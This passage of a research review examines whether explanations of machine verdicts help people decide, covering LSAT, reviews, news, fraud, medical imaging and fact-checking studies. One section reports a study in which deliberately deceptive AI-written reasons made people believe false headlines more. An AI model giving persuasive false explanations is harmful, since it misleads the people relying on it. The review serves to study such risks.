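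An expert wrote the arguments for the LSAT, partly from a preparation book, because no available program could produce reasonable ones. For reviews, some people saw highlights from LIME and others saw highlights chosen by an expert.

On all three tasks, people who saw the machine's verdict and a confidence figure were more accurate than either people or the machine alone. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the machine alone 84%, and people with this help 89%. Adding highlights supporting the machine's answer gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. No type of explanation significantly improved on the confidence figure in any task, and expert highlights did no better than automatic ones.

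The averages combine two opposing effects, because explanations generally made people more likely to accept the machine's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the reviews, where the machine was right 84% of the time, a rise of one percentage point in acceptance of right verdicts offsets a rise of 5.25 points in acceptance of wrong ones. An explanation can therefore make people much more likely to accept wrong verdicts and still leave their overall accuracy unchanged or raise it.

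When the machine was wrong, people who saw the words behind its answer did about 5% better on book reviews than people who saw only its confidence, but worse on beer reviews and LSAT questions. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the mistakes on book reviews for themselves, and may have learned from them to rely on the machine less. Participants saw the right answer after every item, so they could notice when the machine was wrong.

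Showing people the arguments for both answers made them more sceptical but not more accurate. With the adaptive explanations, people followed the machine less often when its confidence was low. But the machine was right on 18 of the 25 reviews in each set where its confidence was lowest, so a reader who doubted all 25 verdicts equally would lose more correct answers than they gained. People needed to identify the seven wrong verdicts in that group, and the one wrong verdict among the 25 reviews on which the machine was confident.

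Participants nevertheless liked the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the adaptive explanations written by an expert said the machine's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the verdict and its confidence. The gap was 16 percentage points for book reviews and 18 for the LSAT. Choosing a design by these ratings would have meant choosing one that did not improve decisions.

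### Reasons written by newer language models

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used LSAT questions again in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, this time with a model that could write its own arguments. This is a retitled version of the paper whose first experiment, on visual puzzles, found no gain in accuracy from adding an explanation to a prediction. For the LSAT experiment, they randomly divided 80 university students into four groups and gave each student ten questions, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four. One group saw the expert arguments from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

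| Help with LSAT questions | Followed right verdicts | Corrected wrong verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verdict and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Verdict and expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Verdict and ChatGPT-5's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's reasons followed more of its right verdicts and corrected more of its wrong ones, and their accuracy was well above the model's 60%. More persuasive reasons alone could not have produced both improvements. One possible cause is the prompt, which asked the model to write a sentence or two about each of the four options and how it related to the argument. Such notes can help a reader compare the options.

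The experiment is small, however. Each figure for wrong verdicts comes from 20 students answering the same four questions, so one unusually helpful explanation could have changed it a lot. No group worked without help, so nobody knows how many of the four the students would have got right alone. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for corrected errors as for overall accuracy, which is probably a mistake. The difference in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but it needs replication with more questions.

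The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing picture in a grid of shapes. Each group again had 20 students and a machine that was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students corrected the machine's errors in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%) when they saw written reasons and in 30 of 80 (37.5%) when they saw a probability for each answer. A test across all four kinds of machine help just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and accuracy did not differ significantly among them.

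The two groups differed in more than whether they saw reasons or probabilities. One group received answers and reasons from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, and the other received answers and probabilities from DCNet, a specialised network. The groups also solved different sets of puzzles, and one set may have contained errors that were easier to spot. Cohen and colleagues therefore call the difference descriptive, and conclude that the best form of help depends on the task.

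They offer a plausible reason why the tasks differed. An LSAT question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can compare them line by line. To check a paragraph about rotating shapes, the reader has to turn the words back into pictures. In addition, DCNet often spread its probabilities over several answers, which gave people a useful warning, whereas ChatGPT-5 frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong LSAT answer.

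On the puzzles, a rule used DCNet's probabilities better than the students did. The rule accepted DCNet's answer when its top two probabilities were more than ten percentage points apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Applying it to the answers of students who had seen the probabilities raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule needs testing on new people and puzzles, but this result also suggests that confidence routing can improve accuracy even when people misuse the probabilities.

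Explanations also affected how sure people felt. In the earlier puzzle experiment, seeing the machine's answer raised the 27 students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their confidence barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale of 1 to 5. Their confidence rose to 3.81 only when they saw an explanation, though the explanation did not make them more accurate.

### Reasons for believing or rejecting a news item

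Readers can answer an LSAT question from its text alone, but they usually need outside information to judge a news report. A written explanation may also introduce facts that they cannot check on the screen.

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (2024), Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues tested explanations of a machine's verdicts on news articles with 406 online workers and 27 journalists. One version showed the article with only the machine's truthfulness rating. Another added a readability score and highlighted emotional language and claims worth checking. The third added a paragraph explaining why the article was true or false. People had prepared the explanations, drawing on the fact-checking site Snopes for the paragraphs, so the experiment tested what a very good system might produce.

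The written paragraphs made the online workers more accurate but had no detectable effect on the journalists' performance. The experiment included only 27 journalists, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit to them. Explanations also raised ratings of usefulness and trust, and could lead the workers to trust the system blindly when it was wrong.

*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) is a later analysis, apparently of the same participants. Both workers and journalists had their highest median accuracy with the written paragraphs, but their scores were also more spread out. An organisation that needs every checker to reach a minimum standard would have to look at the lowest scores as well as the median.

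A wrong verdict can do more harm when a bad reason comes with it. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied 1,192 Americans who judged news headlines or trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw a machine's verdict on each and could then change the rating. Half the participants also saw a reason for each verdict. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

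GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the reasons by completing sentences such as "This is FALSE because...". The researchers generated several for each statement, selected the best using automatic measures and checked them by hand. Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.72.

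Deceptive reasons also changed people's ratings more than honest reasons did. Lies may not be inherently more convincing, since an honest reason often supports what the reader already thinks, which leaves less room for the rating to move. Danry and colleagues also had not preregistered this comparison.

Scores on a short test of reflective thinking made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected that reflective people might resist bad reasons. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a deceptive reason. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the reason, even if true, would not have established the verdict.

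One false headline in the experiment stated that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive reason described a nationwide bus tour for a campaign with a different name. A reader who does not know whether the tour took place can still see that it would not prove the headline. Readers cannot catch the deception this way when the machine invents a fact that would, if true, prove the headline.

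The trivia items also show how hard it can be to judge a reason without outside knowledge. In one example, Danry and colleagues list as true the statement that an aircraft's black box is black. They label as deceptive the reason that the box is bright orange for visibility, but flight recorders are bright orange, so that reason is correct. This error does not affect the results for headlines.

The researchers deliberately made half of the machine's verdicts in this experiment wrong and selected the reasons for quality. The results therefore apply to a malicious or badly broken system, and an honest fact-checker would mislead people less often. But current models write much better than GPT-3, so people may find it harder to spot flaws in the reasons they give for their occasional wrong verdicts.

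### Payments, where time and money count

In fraud detection, analysts' time costs money and some mistakes cost much more than others. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) tested explanations with professional fraud analysts, real transactions and a model already in use. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation from LIME or one of two similar methods.

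The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate, and adding explanations as well recovered only part of the lost accuracy. A study that compared only the score with and without explanations would have favoured explanations, even though the analysts were more accurate with neither.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) later changed the set-up to match real working conditions more closely and found no evidence that the explanations added anything. Both experiments used the same kind of task and the same three methods, so the earlier benefit seems to have depended on details of the design.

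Speed can outweigh a small loss of accuracy. An analyst who spends 90 seconds on each payment and is right 90% of the time makes 36 correct decisions an hour. One who spends 60 seconds and is right 85% of the time makes 51. If there are more payments than the analysts can review, working faster may prevent more fraud, even though it produces nine mistakes an hour instead of four.

Whether an explanation helps a fraud analyst depends on which payments the analyst gets wrong. Suppose a shop earns a 10% margin and bears the loss when it ships goods to a fraudster. Refusing a genuine €20 order costs the shop €2 in lost profit. Approving a fraudulent €1,000 order costs it about €900 in goods, as much as refusing 450 genuine €20 orders. An explanation that helped analysts stop a few large frauds could be worth having even if it lowered their overall accuracy.

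### When a reader can check a reason

A reader can check some claims in a written explanation much more easily than others. Suppose a machine labels the anniversary review from the study by Ott and colleagues as fake, and explains that it gushes and describes little of the room. The reader can confirm both points by reading the review. But the genuine review of the same hotel gushes too, so gushing doesn't help the reader tell them apart.

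To judge whether a feature is a sign of a fake, the reader needs to know how often it occurs in fake and genuine reviews, which the review itself does not show. The worker who counted "My's" could count them correctly and still not know whether they suggested a fake. Similarly, a fraud analyst can confirm that an order's delivery and billing addresses differ, but needs data on past orders to know how often this means fraud rather than a gift. A screen could show these figures next to the reason, for example by stating that 3 in 100 past orders with this feature were fraudulent.

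A reason can also be accurate but leave out what matters most. Bansal and colleagues describe a beer review that begins with praise and ends badly. If the machine calls the review positive and highlights the opening, a reader who checks only the highlighted sentence will find that it is positive and accept the verdict. This may be why explanations did harm on beer reviews even though readers had the full text. Readers have to check the rest of the review to catch the error, and the highlighting discourages this.

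For a claim about the world, the reader needs a source to check the explanation. If the explanation is "The organisation denied it", the reader can't tell from the wording whether the denial exists or the model made it up, but a link to the statement would let them find out. Showing sources without a verdict is a separate form of help. Even without a source, the reader can ask whether the reason, if true, would settle the question, as some of Danry and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

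LSAT questions are unusual because a careful reader can check nearly everything in an explanation against the page. Readers can check very little this way when judging fake reviews, because the useful signs are statistical. The success of ChatGPT-5's reasons on the LSAT is therefore weak evidence that similar reasons would help a review moderator. An easy first test would be to show a few moderators some of the machine's wrong verdicts, with its reasons, and ask them to find the fault using only what is on the screen. If they cannot, better-written reasons are unlikely to help and may make the errors harder to notice.

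## Explaining a verdict on an image to doctors, inspectors and the public

Software usually explains a verdict on an image, such as an X-ray, a skin photograph or a picture of a circuit board, by colouring or outlining the part that contributed most to the verdict. Readers can then look at that part. This could give them an advantage over readers of hotel reviews, provided they can tell from what they see there whether the verdict is right.

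### How software makes a heatmap

Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which learn small visual patterns from labelled images. The network turns an image into a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records how strongly one pattern, such as a rounded shadow, appears in each part of the image. The network calculates its score for a verdict from these grids.

Grad-CAM, a widely used method from 2017, works backwards from the score. If y is the score and Aₖ(i, j) is the strength of pattern k in cell (i, j), the method calculates

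αₖ = average of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) over all cells

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

The first line gives each pattern a weight, which is how fast the score rises as the pattern gets stronger. The second line adds up the weighted patterns in each cell and replaces negative totals with zero. If a cell contains a rounded shadow with strength 3 and weight 0.5, and a rib edge with strength 2 and weight −0.4, its heat is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.7. The software then stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it, often with red for the hottest cells.

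Stretching a heatmap to fit the image makes it look more precise than it is. Some common networks reduce an image to 7 × 7 cells. On a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell would be five centimetres wide, which is wider than a small lung nodule.

Other methods cover one patch of the image at a time and measure how far the score falls, or learn what a normal item looks like and colour anything that differs. A box or outline marks a location without showing which parts of it matter more.

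All these methods show where the evidence for a verdict was, but not why it counted. A red patch over a mole looks the same whether the network responded to an irregular border or to a surgeon's pen mark on the skin. And if the verdict is "normal" because no part of the image looks wrong, there may be nothing to point to.

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a machine classified cancers by stage, meaning how far they had spread. One type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions and notice local errors, but not judge how the machine had worked out the stage from those lesions.

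### Circuit boards and lung lesions

The most favourable result for heatmaps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each judged 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. All participants saw a machine's score from 0 to 100 and knew that a score below 90 meant a suspected defect or lesion. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap.

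The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defects or lesions found and the share of clear images passed.

| Reader and help | Followed right verdicts | Overruled wrong verdicts | Defects or lesions found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% | 93.0% | 96.3% |
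| (Factory machine alone) | | | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 90.4% | 79.1% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% | 90.4% | 83.8% |
| (X-ray machine alone) | | | 71.4% | 82.2% |

With the heatmap, the factory workers followed more correct verdicts and overruled more wrong ones. The radiologists also followed more correct verdicts, but they overruled fewer wrong ones.

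The evidence about wrong verdicts is limited, however. The machines' scores in the table imply that each machine was wrong on only five images (two missed targets and three false alarms). A different five might have given a different result. The machine's errors also contributed little to the factory workers' gain. Workers with a heatmap judged about ten more boards correctly, on average, than workers without one, and the machine was right on nearly all of those ten.

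The heatmap helped the radiologists by reducing false alarms. The averages imply that each raised about 14 false alarms on the 43 clear X-rays with the score alone, and about 10 with the heatmap. The machine raised only three, but it also missed more lesions. The radiologists with heatmaps were right on about 79% of X-rays and the machine on 90%. Balanced accuracy puts the radiologists ahead because it gives the seven X-rays with lesions as much total weight as the 43 without. Compared with the machine, the radiologists with heatmaps raised about five extra false alarms for every extra lesion they found. Senoner and colleagues argue that a missed lesion is worse than an unnecessary CT scan, and most hospitals would probably accept the extra false alarms to find more lesions.

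The teams with heatmaps beat the machine on balanced accuracy, but neither experiment included people working without a machine, so neither could establish complementarity.

### Marked regions compared with typical examples

In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and their partners compared two ways of explaining a diagnosis to 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays and then saw a diagnosis, supposedly from a machine, which was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the regions on which the diagnosis was based. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition next to the patient's, with a note that the machine had found the two similar.

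| | Boxes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the machine was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the machine was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy over all cases | 75.7% | 70.7% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

The last accuracy row is calculated from the counts of right answers. The physicians did about as well with boxes as the machine, which was right on 75% of cases, but did worse with typical examples. The small difference when the machine was wrong was not significant, but each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. It also had no group that saw the diagnosis alone, so the boxes may have improved accuracy, the examples may have reduced it, or both.

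Results for single cases suggest that a box can help physicians diagnose something easy to overlook, such as a rib fracture. When the machine correctly reported a rib fracture, 64% of physicians with a box got the diagnosis right, compared with 46% of those with a typical example. But a box can also make a false finding more convincing. When the machine reported pneumonia on a normal X-ray, 6 of the 28 physicians with a box recognised that the X-ray was normal, compared with 11 of the 28 with an example, though numbers this small could differ by chance.

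The researchers also measured how quickly physicians came to agree with the machine's advice, which they call "simple trust", or reliance without verification. Simple trust was higher when the advice came with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. This is consistent with boxes giving people a reason to stop looking, which saves time and raises accuracy when the diagnosis is right.

Radiologists benefited from boxes only when the machine's stated confidence was low, and other physicians only when it was high. Perhaps non-specialists were easily swayed by high confidence, while radiologists distrusted low-confidence results unless a box showed where to look. But the boxes were also tighter when the stated confidence was high, so box quality changed along with the confidence figure.

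Physicians did not notice much of this. They rated the advice about equally useful with either explanation, and their confidence in their diagnoses did not differ significantly.

Trust is just as hard to interpret in dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2024) used a machine that listed the features of a mole that supported its diagnosis, in terms that dermatologists use. They expected dermatologists to trust the machine more when the features it listed matched their own. They measured the match as twice the number of shared features divided by the sum of the lengths of the two lists. If a dermatologist listed three features and the machine listed two, both also on the dermatologist's list, the match would be (2 × 2) / (3 + 2), or 0.8.

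When the dermatologist and the machine agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between trust and how closely their reasoning matched was 0.087. This was statistically significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust, so the similar reasoning hardly explains why the dermatologists' trust rose.

### A biased model with its fault on display

Ribeiro and colleagues showed how an explanation can reveal when a classifier relies on irrelevant words. A heatmap might similarly reveal when a diagnostic model relies on irrelevant parts of an image, and regulators have recommended explanations partly for this reason.

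Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on hospital clinicians in 13 American states. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that each clinician saw six diagnostic predictions, randomly shown with or without explanations. Some predictions came from an ordinary model and others from a model deliberately given a systematic bias. More than 450 clinicians contributed data, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*.

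pslhub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the ordinary model's predictions and explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided level, while the biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not undo the harm, although the fault was visible in them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

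To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the colour lies over bone, realise that bone is irrelevant to the diagnosis, conclude that the prediction should be ignored, and then make the diagnosis unaided. An engineer looking at many of these heatmaps would see the same odd pattern repeatedly, but a clinician with six predictions has little chance to. Hospitals should therefore check models for bias before doctors use them, rather than leave doctors to discover it from heatmaps.

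### Why heatmaps worked so well in the factory

The factory machine was right on 97.5% of boards, so almost anything that made workers follow it helped them. But following it more often cannot fully explain their gains, because they also overruled more of its errors.

A circuit board is unusually easy to check. The typical defects were missing, wrong or faulty components, and the heatmap coloured the places where a board differed from a faultless one. A worker who sees that every component in a red patch is in place has good grounds to pass the board, but a radiologist who sees a faint shadow in a red patch on a lung still has to decide whether it is a lesion.

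Skill seems to have mattered less. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points among the factory workers, who had almost 14 years' experience on average, and by 6.3 points when Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with untrained online workers. The margins of error overlap widely. People evidently did not need much knowledge of electronics to use the heatmap.

The comparison group also had a hard job, because those workers saw a low score but no hint of where the defect might be, and they spent about five seconds on each board. A heatmap would have been as much a search aid for them as an explanation. The Johns Hopkins result for the rib fracture is consistent with this. A mark can save much of the work when the target is hard to find, but most of the work remains when the difficulty is in interpreting it.

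Senoner and colleagues suggest another reason for the contrast with earlier medical work. In an experiment whose description matches Jabbour's, explanations added only 1.5 points to the benefit of predictions alone. Senoner and colleagues think exposure to a biased model may have reduced participants' trust in all the explanations. That is possible, but people also encounter some bad explanations in ordinary work, so an experiment that includes them may give a more realistic estimate.

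### Experienced readers and wrong advice

Wrong advice misleads inexperienced image readers the most. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, including whether they lose skill by using it.

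A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, directly tested the effect of false marks. Nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, once without help and once with a machine's marks. On some scans, the machine had marked a harmless variation in an artery. The right-hand columns show how often readers rated those scans as unremarkable.

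| Reader's experience | Mammograms right, good suggestion | Mammograms right, wrong suggestion | Brain scans unremarkable, no help | Brain scans unremarkable, false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The three groups of mammogram readers were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were good, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have seen no difference in skill. Their accuracy differed when the suggestions were wrong, and even very experienced readers then got fewer than half of the mammograms right.

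The mammogram figures show how radiologists did with wrong suggestions and with right ones, but not how they would have done unaided, so they may have made some of the same errors without the wrong suggestions. The aneurysm experiment has the better comparison, because the same readers also saw the same scans without marks. However, each of its percentages comes from 30 readings, apparently by three people, which is too few to conclude that very experienced readers are immune.

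One response is to tell readers when a verdict is too uncertain to use. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an early test of this on mammograms.

Dental students may be vulnerable in the same way. *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 60 dental teachers and 62 students looked for bone loss between the roots of teeth on X-rays. Accuracy was 87.8% without help, 84.0% with visual marks and 84.4% with written recommendations. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the trial shows no gain from the help but does not establish that it did harm.

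Students who saw visual marks agreed with the machine's mistakes significantly more often on certain difficult teeth. This result needs confirmation, because picking out particular teeth from many makes a chance finding more likely. The teachers reacted differently to the marks and ended the task less confident than the students. They may have doubted themselves when they disagreed with the machine.

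Inexperienced readers also have the most to gain when the machine is right. An earlier experiment on chest X-rays, which AuntMinnieEurope describes in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, suggested that physicians outside radiology may especially benefit from explained advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reviews evidence that benefit and risk are both greatest for junior readers. But senior readers also gained in its own data on collapsed lungs, where specialists in emergency medicine improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases.

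Machine assistance can also increase false alarms. In *Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation* (2026), emergency clinicians using a machine found about the same share of critical abnormalities on head scans as radiologists working without one. But across the readers, the machine raised the share of abnormalities found and lowered the share of normal scans correctly cleared. Readers may therefore have found more abnormalities at least partly because they were more willing to call a scan abnormal.

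### Ignoring a correct verdict on a brain scan

Doctors also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024), Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees to look for bleeding in the brain on 50 head scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions, once without help, once with a machine's verdict, and once with the verdict and marks on the scan.

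Marks reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on the more difficult scans that showed bleeding. The same trial appears to have been published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes groups of 50 radiologists and 75 novices, and reports that correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no help. A reader who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with such advice.

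This figure compares marked advice with no help, and only on scans where the advice was right. It cannot show what the marks added to the advice, or how readers did when the marks were in the wrong place. The marks also did not save a significant amount of time, perhaps because readers spent any time saved on checking them.

Ignoring correct advice lowered performance more than following wrong advice did. This may be partly because the advice was correct on 40 of the 50 scans and wrong on ten, so readers had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. A reader who rejected one in ten of the correct verdicts would get four diagnoses wrong. The same reader would have to accept four of the ten wrong verdicts to make as many errors through over-reliance.

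Results were similar in other medical tasks. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee scans and heart tracings. The machine's advice raised accuracy by only two percentage points on average. Participants neglected the advice more often than they relied on it too much, and neglecting it did more harm.

Experience protects less against ignoring a correct suggestion than against accepting a false mark. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looked at images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to change a right first answer to a wrong one despite a correct suggestion from the machine. Non-experts more often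 corrected a wrong first answer. The evidence for these differences is modest (p = 0.042), but a department that gives marks only to its juniors, assuming that seniors need no help, could be making a mistake.

### Written reasons, skin photographs and the public

Language models can give reasons for a verdict, which a heatmap leaves out. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes a comparison by researchers at MIT and their partners. People saw a machine's prediction and confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heatmap or a written explanation from a language model. Lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, and clinicians listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions.

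Every kind of explanation made the lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the machine. Written explanations persuaded them most and raised their confidence even when the machine was wrong. They often found vague, generic reasons more convincing than specific ones. This preference makes readers less likely to catch errors, because they can't check a vague reason against the photograph.

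Clinicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people and did best with the prediction alone. This conflicts with Senoner and colleagues' finding that heatmaps helped radiologists. However, the two experiments used different images and questions, and naming possible skin diseases depends on much more than finding the right spot. The clinicians and lay people are also hard to compare directly because each group had a different task.

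The format of a written explanation may also matter. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists language-model advice in several formats. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Steps may give the reader more places to notice a mistake, such as a description of a shadow that is not on the scan.

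In the MIT comparison, the machine did better when signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when a photograph had unusual features or irrelevant objects in it. A heatmap could in principle help in the second kind of case by showing that the machine had reacted to a ruler or a pen mark. But the results from Jabbour's clinicians suggest that readers may see this and still follow the verdict.

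The public faces a similar problem with deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced or altered a person's face. Groh, Epstein and colleagues showed real and fake videos to 15,016 people online in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022). People and the leading detection model of the time were similarly accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. People who saw the model's prediction were more accurate than people or the model alone, but wrong predictions often made them less accurate.

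Groh and colleagues also altered videos in ways that disrupt how people perceive faces. This hurt people's performance but mostly didn't affect the model's, which suggests that the two were using different evidence. The experiment tested predictions without marks on the video, and its fakes predate today's video generators. A mark on the mouth might help if it drew attention to teeth that blur when the person speaks. But if the model relies on pixel patterns that people can't see, the viewer will find nothing odd there and be unable to tell a correct detection from a false alarm.

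## Showing evidence, criticism or opposing arguments instead of a verdict

When a machine shows a verdict on a text or an image, people often follow it whether it is right or wrong, and an explanation usually makes them follow it more. A designer can instead hide the verdict and show only what the machine found, such as sources, possible faults or the case for each answer, so that people have to decide for themselves. How much this helps depends on whether they can check what they see and how much of it they would have found without help.

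### Checking sentences written by Gemini

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot wrote for its users in late 2023 and early 2024. In an answer about why some lakes are green, for example, Gemini wrote that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. The participants were online workers whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill.

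The machine was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, that Jain and colleagues trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, wrote its reasoning on each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict among the rest. The machine's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs gave "accurate", the confidence would be 0.61.

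The machine was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with five or six ratings per sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the machine's confidence was 0.62 or less, the machine was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those 280 and the machine's verdict for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, about 30 more correct answers than the machine alone.

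This worked better than the routing that Xu and colleagues tried on a mixture of tasks, mainly because the confidence score here predicted the machine's errors well. However, Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller.

### Nine kinds of help on the doubtful sentences

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the machine could help people with the sentences it was worst at. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. One group saw only the machine's web searches and their results. Another also saw the quotations the machine had selected. Six groups saw different combinations of the evidence with reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score. The last group saw what the researchers called a debate, with one complete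 output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate.

Suppose the sentence is "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C." The version with quotations might show that adults need 40 mg a day, from a health page, and that strawberries contain 58.8 mg per 100 g, from a food database. A reader can draw the conclusion from those two figures without knowing the machine's verdict.

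The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for five of the ten groups.

| Help | All 280 | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

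(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.)

Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised average accuracy. They helped when the machine was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the machine may often find useful sources even when it draws the wrong conclusion from them. With the machine's reasoning and verdict added, people gained more when it was right but lost about 16 points when it was wrong.

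The better of these two screens therefore depends on how often the machine is right. If the effects in the table held for other sentences, the screen with the verdict would give higher accuracy once the machine was right more than about 74% of the time. On the doubtful sentences it was right only 60.5% of the time, so quotations alone did better. A team that tested both screens on all its cases might choose the one with the verdict, even if quotations alone would work better for the cases that routing sends to people.

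The evidence for quotations is weaker than it looks in the table. The p-value for the comparison with the unaided group was 0.023, apparently without correction for comparing nine kinds of help with that group. Quotations did significantly better than two other kinds of help (the opposing outputs, and the verdict with its confidence score), but not significantly better than the other six. All nine slowed people down, and the bare search results took longest to use.

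When the researchers offered a bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy, people with quotations scored 72.4% and people without help scored 68.9%, a difference that was no longer significant. On the sentences the machine got wrong, the bonus raised unaided accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, but people who saw the machine's reasoning still followed its wrong verdicts.

### How much of the gain came from practice

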